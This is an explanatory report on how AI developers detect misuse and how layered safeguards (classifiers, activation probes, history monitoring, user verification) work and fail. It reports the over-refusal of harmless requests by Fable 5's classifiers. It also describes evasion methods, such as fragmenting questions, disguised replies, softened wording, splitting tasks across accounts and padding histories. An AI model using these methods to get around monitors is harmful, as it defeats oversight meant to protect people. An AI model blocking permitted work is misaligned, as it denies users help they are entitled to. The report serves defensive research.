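### How much threat reports can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misuse happens. Company reports are much weaker evidence of how common it is, because companies publish only some of the cases they detect. Changes in the number of known cases are also hard to interpret. If 1,000 people misuse a model every year and the developer's detection rate improves from 10% to 20%, known cases double from 100 to 200 even though the amount of misuse is the same.

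Each company also sees only part of the misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different models for different parts of an operation. In the dating fraud, for instance, Claude wrote the conversations and another company's model produced the pictures. Anthropic may discover an influence campaign while its operators are still planning it, but it has to rely on outside research to learn what happens after publication.

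The companies mostly judge for themselves how much their models helped. For its cyber cases, Anthropic assesses uplift by whether AI made an operation faster, larger or deeper. That is reasonable, but there is no control group of similar criminals without Claude, so its statement that a campaign would previously have required a team of skilled people is an expert opinion rather than a measured result.

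The companies also have a commercial interest in how their reports look. ABC News noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report, and Google sells security products against the attacks it describes. A company might exaggerate threats to look vigilant, or leave out embarrassing failures. Anthropic did disclose some failures, though, including that the chikungunya platform's operator quickly returned.

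Outsiders can check some cases better than others. Anthropic began investigating the Central African operation after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Influence campaigns also leave public traces. The operators of a Russian campaign that OpenAI had exposed earlier promoted an organisation called IBI, whose website lists UNICEF as a partner. UNICEF denied this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The biology cases are much harder to check because Anthropic has withheld almost every identifying detail.

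### Why the best-protected models hardly appear

All but one of the cases in Anthropic's September report involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception, a distillation case, involved a model in the Fable or Mythos class, the company's most capable and most heavily safeguarded.

Strong safeguards are one explanation, and some direct evidence supports it. The Chinese AI company Zhipu wanted to train its own model on Fable's cybersecurity answers, but Anthropic found that Fable's safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The bird flu researcher also ended up using weaker models, so in both cases the safeguards protected one model without stopping the project.

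The newest models also had less time to appear in the report. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, less than three months before the end of the period, and many of the published investigations began before then. It gave Mythos models only to selected organisations, so few criminals could have used them without stealing access. Suppose a report contains 30 cases spread evenly over nine months, and a new model is available for the last three months and accounts for a tenth of the misuse in that time. On average, the model would appear in only one case, and there would be more than a one-in-three chance that it appeared in none, even if its safeguards were no better than those of older models.

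Anthropic may also have missed cases. The chikungunya platform reached Claude through a service that did not retain conversations, so Anthropic could not see them. People who can get past Fable's safeguards may also be unusually good at avoiding detection. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to publish how many misuse attempts it detects on each model, including failed ones, relative to that model's usage. It would also need to estimate how many attempts it misses.

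## How do layered safeguards block harmful requests, and when do they fail together?

The safeguards that led Zhipu to give up on Fable are layered, so a request that gets past one may still fail at another. Anthropic combines refusal training, safety classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Refusals and classifiers act within seconds, before the user has a complete answer.

### One request, several layers

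Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical and buries the question in a long, innocent-looking message. An input classifier, usually a smaller language model, reads the message and scores how harmful it looks. If the score is above a threshold set by the developer, the system blocks the message.

If the message passes, the main model processes it. For every piece of text, the model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text's meaning. A probe is a very small classifier that turns these numbers into another harm score. Running it takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the activations.

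The model may then refuse because of its training. If it starts to answer instead, an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says a developer can also respond to a high score by changing the answer, ending the session, sending the conversation to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contacting law enforcement.

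These classifiers differ mainly in how much work they take to build and how much compute they take to run. A developer can build one quickly by writing instructions for an existing language model, but running that model on every message is slow and expensive. Training a dedicated classifier takes longer, but each check then uses less compute. A probe uses the least compute, though the developer generally has to retrain it for each new version of the main model.

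### Training classifiers from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples for chemical weapons. Allowed categories include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

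A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also have a language model invent new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless text from contractors. They then train the classifiers to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The output classifier learns to predict from each partial answer whether the whole answer will be harmful, so that it can stop an answer before it is finished.

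When a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse. The harmless categories matter too, because a classifier trained on few harmless examples about chemistry might learn to block the whole subject.

No one found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early prototype, but it refused many more harmless requests than later versions did. A good classifier can fail because of the software around it. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let the system keep sending text to the user for a short time after the output classifier flagged it.

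Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

One attack could defeat both classifiers in the 2025 design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an attacker could get a harmful question past the input classifier by scattering it in fragments through harmless text, and get the answer past the output classifier by having the model reply in disguised terms. The output classifier could not decode these terms because it never received the question.

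The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the question. This made attacks harder but cost 50% more. To save money, they added a cheaper classifier that screens all the traffic and passes on only the suspicious part, about 10%. In the final version, a probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5%. A larger classifier examines those conversations, and the system combines its score with the probe's. Because a flag from the probe doesn't block anything by itself, the developer can make the probe very sensitive without annoying many users.

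The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
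| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system's clearest improvement is that it uses less computation. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but most of that drop did not come from the new design, because their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic. Two of the other new designs refused less than the final one.

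The gain in robustness is less certain because the estimate is based on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, no attack on the final system got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, whereas four attacks on the older design did.

### Probes against cyber misuse

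Google has also deployed probes to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short messages often failed on long ones. One reason is that many probes average their scores over the whole text, so a harmful paragraph in a long document hardly changes the result. Some of the paper's new probes use the highest-scoring parts of the text instead.

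The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to look for misuse, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining a probe with a language model worked better still. The combined system allows a request if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if very high, and sends the rest to the language model. One combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

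Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes also covered only users' messages, not the model's responses.

A newer probe covers both. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. They divided long recordings of AI agents at work into short passages and had a language model label over a million of them as harmful or harmless. A probe trained this way can flag a harmful request, let the model's refusal through, and flag the exchange again if the model later starts to help.

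In tests, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages while flagging 5.4% of harmless but difficult sessions. A general language model, Kimi K3, detected 72.7% with its threshold set in the same way. The probe slowed Beam's text generation by 0.6% if it had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% if it shared one, with 64 people using the system.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded, and only 0.56% both succeeded and went undetected by the probe. But for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, the probe missed at least one successful attack. The automated attacker had never been run against the probe, so someone who could learn from which attempts it flagged would probably do better.

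Researchers disagree about whether specialised detectors are better than general models. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia et al., 2025) found that capable general models outperformed specialised systems. Alfano and colleagues found the opposite for long agent sessions, but on single requests the general models in their tests were better at catching misuse when the threshold allowed few false positives. A specialised probe may have an advantage mainly in the kind of work it was trained on.

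### The threshold and the safety margin

All these systems turn a score into a decision in the same way. If $s$ is the harm score and $\tau$ is the threshold, the system acts when

$$s>\tau.$$

Lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company sets the threshold low to leave a safety margin, because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and users can sometimes trick them.

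Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and an openly harmful request scores 90. With a blocking threshold of 80, an attacker has to find a wording that lowers the score by just over 10 points, and with a threshold of 40, by just over 50. But the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 80.

Fable 5's classifiers flagged many harmless requests. A reporter's question, "What is protein?", triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic later fixed that case. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports. Most users would have met far fewer blocks, because the test consists largely of the subjects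 that the classifiers screen most closely.

### Why rare misuse makes false positives so important

Suppose that of a million requests on sensitive subjects, 10 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will block about 10 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 1,000 is malicious.

Changing the detection rate makes little difference to these numbers. A classifier that caught only 90% would let through about one more malicious request, but cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% would flag about 9,500 fewer harmless ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point about email filters. In its example, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human reviewers. If the true rate were 1.5%, it would send 750.

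A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text can be badly wrong for another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a probe to block 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The rate can also be much lower on other text. Alfano and colleagues' probe, set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions, flagged only 0.56% of ordinary programming sessions. For the same reason, Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate for all traffic is weak evidence of how often a chemist gets blocked.

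Blocking 1,000 harmless requests for each malicious one might be reasonable if the malicious one could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for phishing emails.

A second check can remove many of the false positives. Suppose a larger classifier re-examines everything the first one flagged, and it clears 99% of the harmless requests but mistakenly clears 5% of the malicious ones. The system then blocks only about 100 harmless requests and still stops 9.4 of the 10 malicious ones on average. Anthropic and Google also use this kind of arrangement to save money.

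Developers can also arrange layers so that any one of them can block a request. This catches more misuse, but it also blocks every harmless request that any layer flags by mistake. These extra false positives are justified only if the layers miss different harmful requests.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a classifier and a probe each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the system blocks a request if either flags it. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful requests get past both. But if the probe misses 60% of the harmful requests that get past the classifier, 10% × 60% = 6% get past both. Adding the probe still reduces misses from 10% to 6%, but six times as many harmful requests get through as would if the misses were independent.

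Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that check the same request:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the layers' miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss rates are 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09$\rho$. The chance that both layers miss a request is then 1% with zero correlation, 6% with a correlation of about 0.56, and 10% with perfect correlation, when the second layer catches nothing that the first misses.

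A developer who tests each layer separately learns $p_1$ and $p_2$ but not $\rho$. Layers may fail on the same requests because they were trained on similar data or rely on the same clues, even if one classifies text and the other classifies activations.

### Monitors that miss what the model answers

The model's own refusal is also a safeguard, so a classifier is most useful on the harmful requests that the model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether classifiers and probes catch those requests. He had a language model write blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests. Other models and human checkers confirmed that the purpose of each request stayed the same. He then gave each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google.

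Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. To check whether the indirect requests were milder, so that answering them did less harm, Karne had two AI graders judge the answers against the original requests. For 86% of the requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer form, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

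Karne ran the same requests through four text classifiers and three monitors that read Gemma's activations, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless messages. All seven caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 94% of the blunt requests, which Gemma almost always refused anyway, but only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

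Much of this seems to happen because both the model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so softening the words weakens several layers together. Karne tested this inside one classifier, Qwen3Guard, by changing its activations the way blunter wording normally does. Before the change, the classifier flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Afterward, it flagged all of them, although their text was the same.

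Combining monitors helped very little. Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of these, and the best pair missed 108, but the pair raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.8%. The best single monitor missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to give the same 1.8% rate, so most of the pair's benefit came from blocking more requests. When Karne held the total false-positive rate at 1%, using all seven monitors was worse than using the best one, because each monitor had to flag fewer requests.

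Retraining worked much better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on some of the harmful requests in all three wordings and tested it on others. The share of indirect requests answered by Gemma that it caught rose from 24% to 98%. But it also started to flag 16% of harmless, indirectly worded requests, because it had learned to associate indirect wording with harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data brought that down to about 1%, and the classifier still caught 89% of the harmful ones.

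Training on harmless requests that look harmful, the usual remedy for false positives, was much less reliable. In one version of the experiment, it reduced detection to about 4%. Those harmless examples tended to be indirect, so the classifier learned not to flag indirect requests.

Karne's results apply to single requests in English and to publicly available monitors. They do not show how often the classifiers on Anthropic's or Google's own products would miss the same requests. A developer could measure this with fairly little effort by recording which harmful requests its model answers and counting how many of those its classifiers catch.

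### An experiment with seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open-weight models from 2023. Their paper revises an earlier version, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, in which two safeguards could seem to fail together only because the simulated attacker had repeated the same search against both.

One experiment compared safeguards with an unprotected model. An automated attacker attempted the same 100 harmful requests against the unprotected model several times and largely succeeded on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. When it attacked each safeguard separately, no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above 0.62. The safeguards did fail together, but most of the overlap arose because the model answered some requests much more readily than others. The experiment could not attribute the shared failures to similarities in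 how the safeguards worked.

Only one of the seven safeguards was strong. On the main test model, a dedicated classifier reduced the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. But when an AI attacker rewrote the requests in its own words, 19% got past the classifier, even though this attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts.

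The full set of seven safeguards reduced the original attacker's success rate to 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the classifier's 3%. It also refused 83% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, compared with 26% for the classifier alone. Some of those refusals came from interactions between the layers, since the full set refused 23 of the 100 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused.

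The researchers also tested the other six safeguards without the strong classifier. They would have expected 47% of attacks to get past all six, based on tests of each one alone, but 57% did. A developer who calculates the strength of a whole system from tests of its parts may therefore be too optimistic about both misuse and false positives.

Small models and mostly ineffective safeguards are a poor guide to how well a carefully built commercial system works. There is also evidence that layers can complement each other. In *Gandalf the Red* (2025), each of three defences caught some attacks that the other two missed, so together they did better than any one alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than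 combining two classifiers, at the same false-positive rate.

Karne's probes did not help in this way, perhaps because they learned from general examples of harmful requests and relied on the same wording. Anthropic trained its probe for one narrow field, with many examples of jailbreaks. But Cunningham and colleagues used recorded attacks for this comparison, and an attacker who knows about both layers can look for an attack that defeats both.

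### Could a filter ever be perfect?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no filter of a certain kind can protect every possible language model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that anyone can create the lock quickly but opening it takes a long computation. The argument is roughly as follows:

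1. People can word innocent prompts in a great many ways, and the choice of wording can carry a hidden message.
2. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt.
3. A model with enough computing time can recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, and without solving it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.
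5. The filter must therefore let the harmful prompt through or block innocent prompts as well.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers consider plausible but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals when it checks a prompt. The speed assumption is realistic because a filter as large as the model would be expensive, and the developer would also have to make sure it was safe.

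Filters that check a model's answers can also fail. Ball and colleagues proved that some models could give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result covers cases where the harm is hard to recognise from the answer itself. They give the example of a complicated business plan that would subtly exclude certain customers.

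The strongest objection is that the proof shows only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in a contrived way, and no company has a reason to train a model to look for puzzles hidden in people's wording. They reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

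Some real jailbreaks exploit the same gap between a strong model and a weaker filter. The scattered questions that defeated Anthropic's 2025 classifiers worked because the main model could put the fragments together and the input classifier did not. Probes reduce this gap because they use the main model's computations. The proof does not cover filters with that kind of access, so it does not show whether they will work.

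A filter can be useful even if a determined attacker can eventually get past it, partly because disguising a request often makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on Claude Opus 4 using harmless science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A novice trying to make a weapon would have trouble telling which answers were wrong.

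An imperfect filter also hinders anyone who needs many answers and has no universal jailbreak. Suppose a person needs 20 answers, and each request independently has an 80% chance of getting past the filter. His chance of getting all 20 without being blocked is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But a block only stops him if it has further consequences, such as a ban, since otherwise he can reword the question.

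## What do monitoring over time and checks on users add?

To ban someone, a developer has to connect a request to the person who sent it, and usually to that person's earlier requests. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot do this, and it can miss a plan that becomes apparent only across many questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give the example of a man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many harmless people might ask one of these questions, but few would ask all three.

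Monitoring a user's history helps because weak clues add up. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of the requests that belong to a harmful plan and 3% of innocent ones, which makes it almost useless for judging a single request. Over 100 independent requests, however, 88% of people carrying out such a plan would set off at least seven flags, compared with 3% of innocent users. An attacker can pad his history with harmless questions. If only half of his 100 requests belong to the plan, his chance of setting off at least seven flags falls to about 48%.

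### Tracking one user's queries

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to test defences that remember earlier requests. They assume the kind of attack that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied, in which the attacker asks a strong model for harmless-looking pieces of a task and leaves the rest to a weak model that never refuses. The defender can see every query from his account and tries to flag him before he finishes. The benchmark measures how much the strong model helps him by subtracting one success rate from another:

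$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks he completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone.

Existing questions were unsuitable for this test because weak models could already answer many of them, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of one leading set without refusing. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from that set to make them more dangerous, producing 4,800 candidates. They narrowed these to the 4,042 on which several strong, compliant models agreed on the answer, then to the 1,227 that Claude refused, and finally to 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong. They also produced some cybersecurity questions.

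GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting up the questions raised it to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Splitting helped most against models that refused reliably. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less, the best jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting.

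The pieces were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The researchers measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 reached 71% for jailbreaks and 60% for the pieces. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 89% and 76%.

The simplest history-based defence checked each user's most recent queries. An attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless queries to push the harmful ones out. A better version kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model read them together. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, the detection score rose from 71% to 86%. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 76% to 79%, so a history is much more useful to a model that can interpret it. Padding the history with harmless queries still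 caused many more false positives. The users were simulated, with histories drawn at random from a pool of prompts, so the results may not carry over to real people.

### Following an attack across accounts

Tracking each user separately fails if the attacker opens several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for this case. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to block the newest. About 99% of traffic skips this last step, so most users notice no delay.

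The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among ordinary conversations. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor without memory caught 75% of the attacks and refused a request in 2.7% of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the one without memory caught 55%, and each refused a request in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

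The monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and real traffic probably contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. If the monitor wrongly interrupted 1.5% of harmless conversations, it would interrupt 15,000 a day on a service with a million of them.

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They delayed detection by changing their vocabulary, which led to improvements in the monitor. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variants of an attack after switching accounts.

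*TwinGate* (2026) describes another system that looks for related requests without knowing who sent them. Adaptations of both designs were among the ten defences that failed in Sun and colleagues' experiments with unlinkable accounts. An attacker who learned from seeing which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach. Offline monitoring has an advantage here because it doesn't have to give the attacker an immediate response.

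Innocent people can also look like a coordinated group, for example when hundreds of students work on the same homework. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives a limit for campaigns to copy a model through its answers. If an innocent group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in a given week with probability π, a test with a false-alarm rate of α can detect the campaign with probability at most

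$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If such a group appears in half of all weeks and the developer accepts a false alarm in 1% of weeks, the developer can catch the campaign at most 2% of the time. To do better, it needs evidence beyond the queries, such as who owns the accounts.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often attackers split their work this way. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) notes that estimating the frequency would require private usage logs.

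### Offline monitoring and data retention

Offline monitoring can use larger, slower classifiers because no user is waiting for an answer. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to use it to find jailbreaks that people were using in practice and measure how quickly new ones appeared. But in its February 2026 risk report, in the chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized this measure" because it was not "actionable enough to prioritize". By then, it was learning about jailbreaks from outside testers and from hackers it paid to find them.

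Four months later, Anthropic made 30-day retention of all traffic a condition of using its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for business customers. The purpose is to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests. With earlier models, paying customers could opt out of retention, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic says that it logs all human access to the data, does not train on it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

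The change was only partly a reversal, because in February Anthropic was discussing jailbreaks for weapons work, while much of the later argument concerns cyberattacks and stolen accounts. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it had caught several attacks on its customers, by people using compromised accounts or keys, only by looking across many requests. But Anthropic's newer monitoring also looks for biological misuse.

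Retained conversations also let a developer investigate its own failures. The setting that had switched off the biological classifiers on contractors' chats for eleven months also stopped the system from recording flags. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later had another model search them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but The Next Web reports that all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

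Retention is a serious problem for banks, hospitals and law firms, which may be unable to let another company hold their data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the scheme, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, where automated systems search for signs of misuse over time. The systems send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, so Anthropic cannot check their traffic over time.

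This arrangement suits a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen key, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It is much weaker if the customer itself is malicious, since the warnings would go to the people planning the harm. Anthropic would then have to rely on its real-time classifiers and its earlier vetting of the customer.

Some people also worry about who else might see retained data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "now adjacent concepts". A promise to use data only for safety does not remove this concern, because governments may consider their own investigations a matter of safety.

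### Investigations, bans and warnings to other companies

A flag only starts an investigation. *Threat Intelligence* describes how Anthropic's investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who it was. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its classifiers. Leads also come from outside partners and public information, which helps when an attacker's requests look ordinary.

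A banned user may open another account, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did within days, or move to another company's model. Anthropic therefore shares some findings with governments and other companies. A warning can let another company recognise someone whose requests would look harmless on their own, but it also spreads suspicion about a person who may be innocent. There is little public evidence of how often such warnings stop an attack.

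### Access for verified users

Checks on users can also happen before the model answers. In Wybitul's proposal, a classifier sorts the model's output into risk categories, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Everyday questions need no verification, but for advanced biology, chemical synthesis or cybersecurity, the user must have an organisational email address and confirmation of employment from an authorised representative. An outside company would verify users, so the developer would not need to build its own identity system. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

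Checks on users give the developer information that an attacker cannot supply just by typing it into a prompt, and they make new accounts harder to obtain. Wybitul acknowledges that they also reduce privacy, make access unequal and inconvenience users. An independent security researcher, for instance, may have no employer to vouch for her.

A user's affiliation doesn't reveal what they intend. A check on employment alone might have approved the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases, so the developer also has to judge the institution and its projects.

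OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, relaxes some safeguards for security professionals who verify their identity. Anthropic's equivalent for biology lets a small number of researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps its cybersecurity safeguards on. Removing only the safeguards that hinder someone's work limits the damage if that person turns out to be untrustworthy.

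Such schemes matter to honest scientists because the ordinary safeguards also affect legitimate research. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

### Exemptions and stolen keys

Anthropic exempted some customers from its biological classifiers well before Fable 5. As of February 2026, one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. Anthropic was also willing to serve its models without these classifiers on secret US government networks, to anyone with the necessary clearance and access. Millions of people hold such clearances, though far fewer are likely to use Claude on those networks.

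In November 2025, Anthropic stopped exempting whole organisations and began exempting individual employees who could show that they needed an exemption. It also began to consider whether an organisation's work could itself increase the risk of harm. Both changes reduce the number of people who can misuse an exemption, but 10,000 is still a large number of people to trust with one.

Suppose each of 10,000 exempt accounts has a one-in-20,000 chance per year of falling into the wrong hands. The chance that at least one does so is

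$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 39\%.$$

The chance of a biological attack is far lower than 39%, because most people who steal access keys probably want money or free use of the model, and anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to make it. But the thief would not need a jailbreak, which is the hardest step for most other users.

Anthropic considers this route to a weapon unlikely "though not implausible", and expects to grant more exemptions over time. It sets security requirements for trusted customers, monitors how they use the models and searches criminal markets for stolen keys. Monitoring matters most for these customers because no classifier blocks their requests.

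Unauthorised access can last for weeks before a developer learns of it. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes.

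### When should a company tell the police?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life, according to police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to report it. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting the police. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*, about a dozen employees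 had debated the decision after the user described scenarios of gun violence over several days.

The monitoring did find the account and lead to a ban. But a ban removes only the model's help, and someone planning a shooting may not need that help. The ban also didn't keep her off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

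The case for reporting is strongest when the company knows something nobody else does. Police can talk to the person or look for weapons, which a chatbot company can't do. A report in June would have given the police a chance to prevent the attack eight months later, though no one can know whether they would have succeeded.

OpenAI had already loosened its threshold for reporting accounts in the months before the letter. It now recognises that a dangerous person may not mention a target, a method and a time in a conversation, and mental health and behavioural experts help it with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the same account today, it would report it. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

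A looser threshold will also lead to more innocent people being reported to the police. Many people write violent fiction, or describe violent thoughts because they are frightened by them. If they expect to be reported, they may stop asking for help. A police visit can also harm people, particularly someone in a mental health crisis or in a country where the police abuse their powers.

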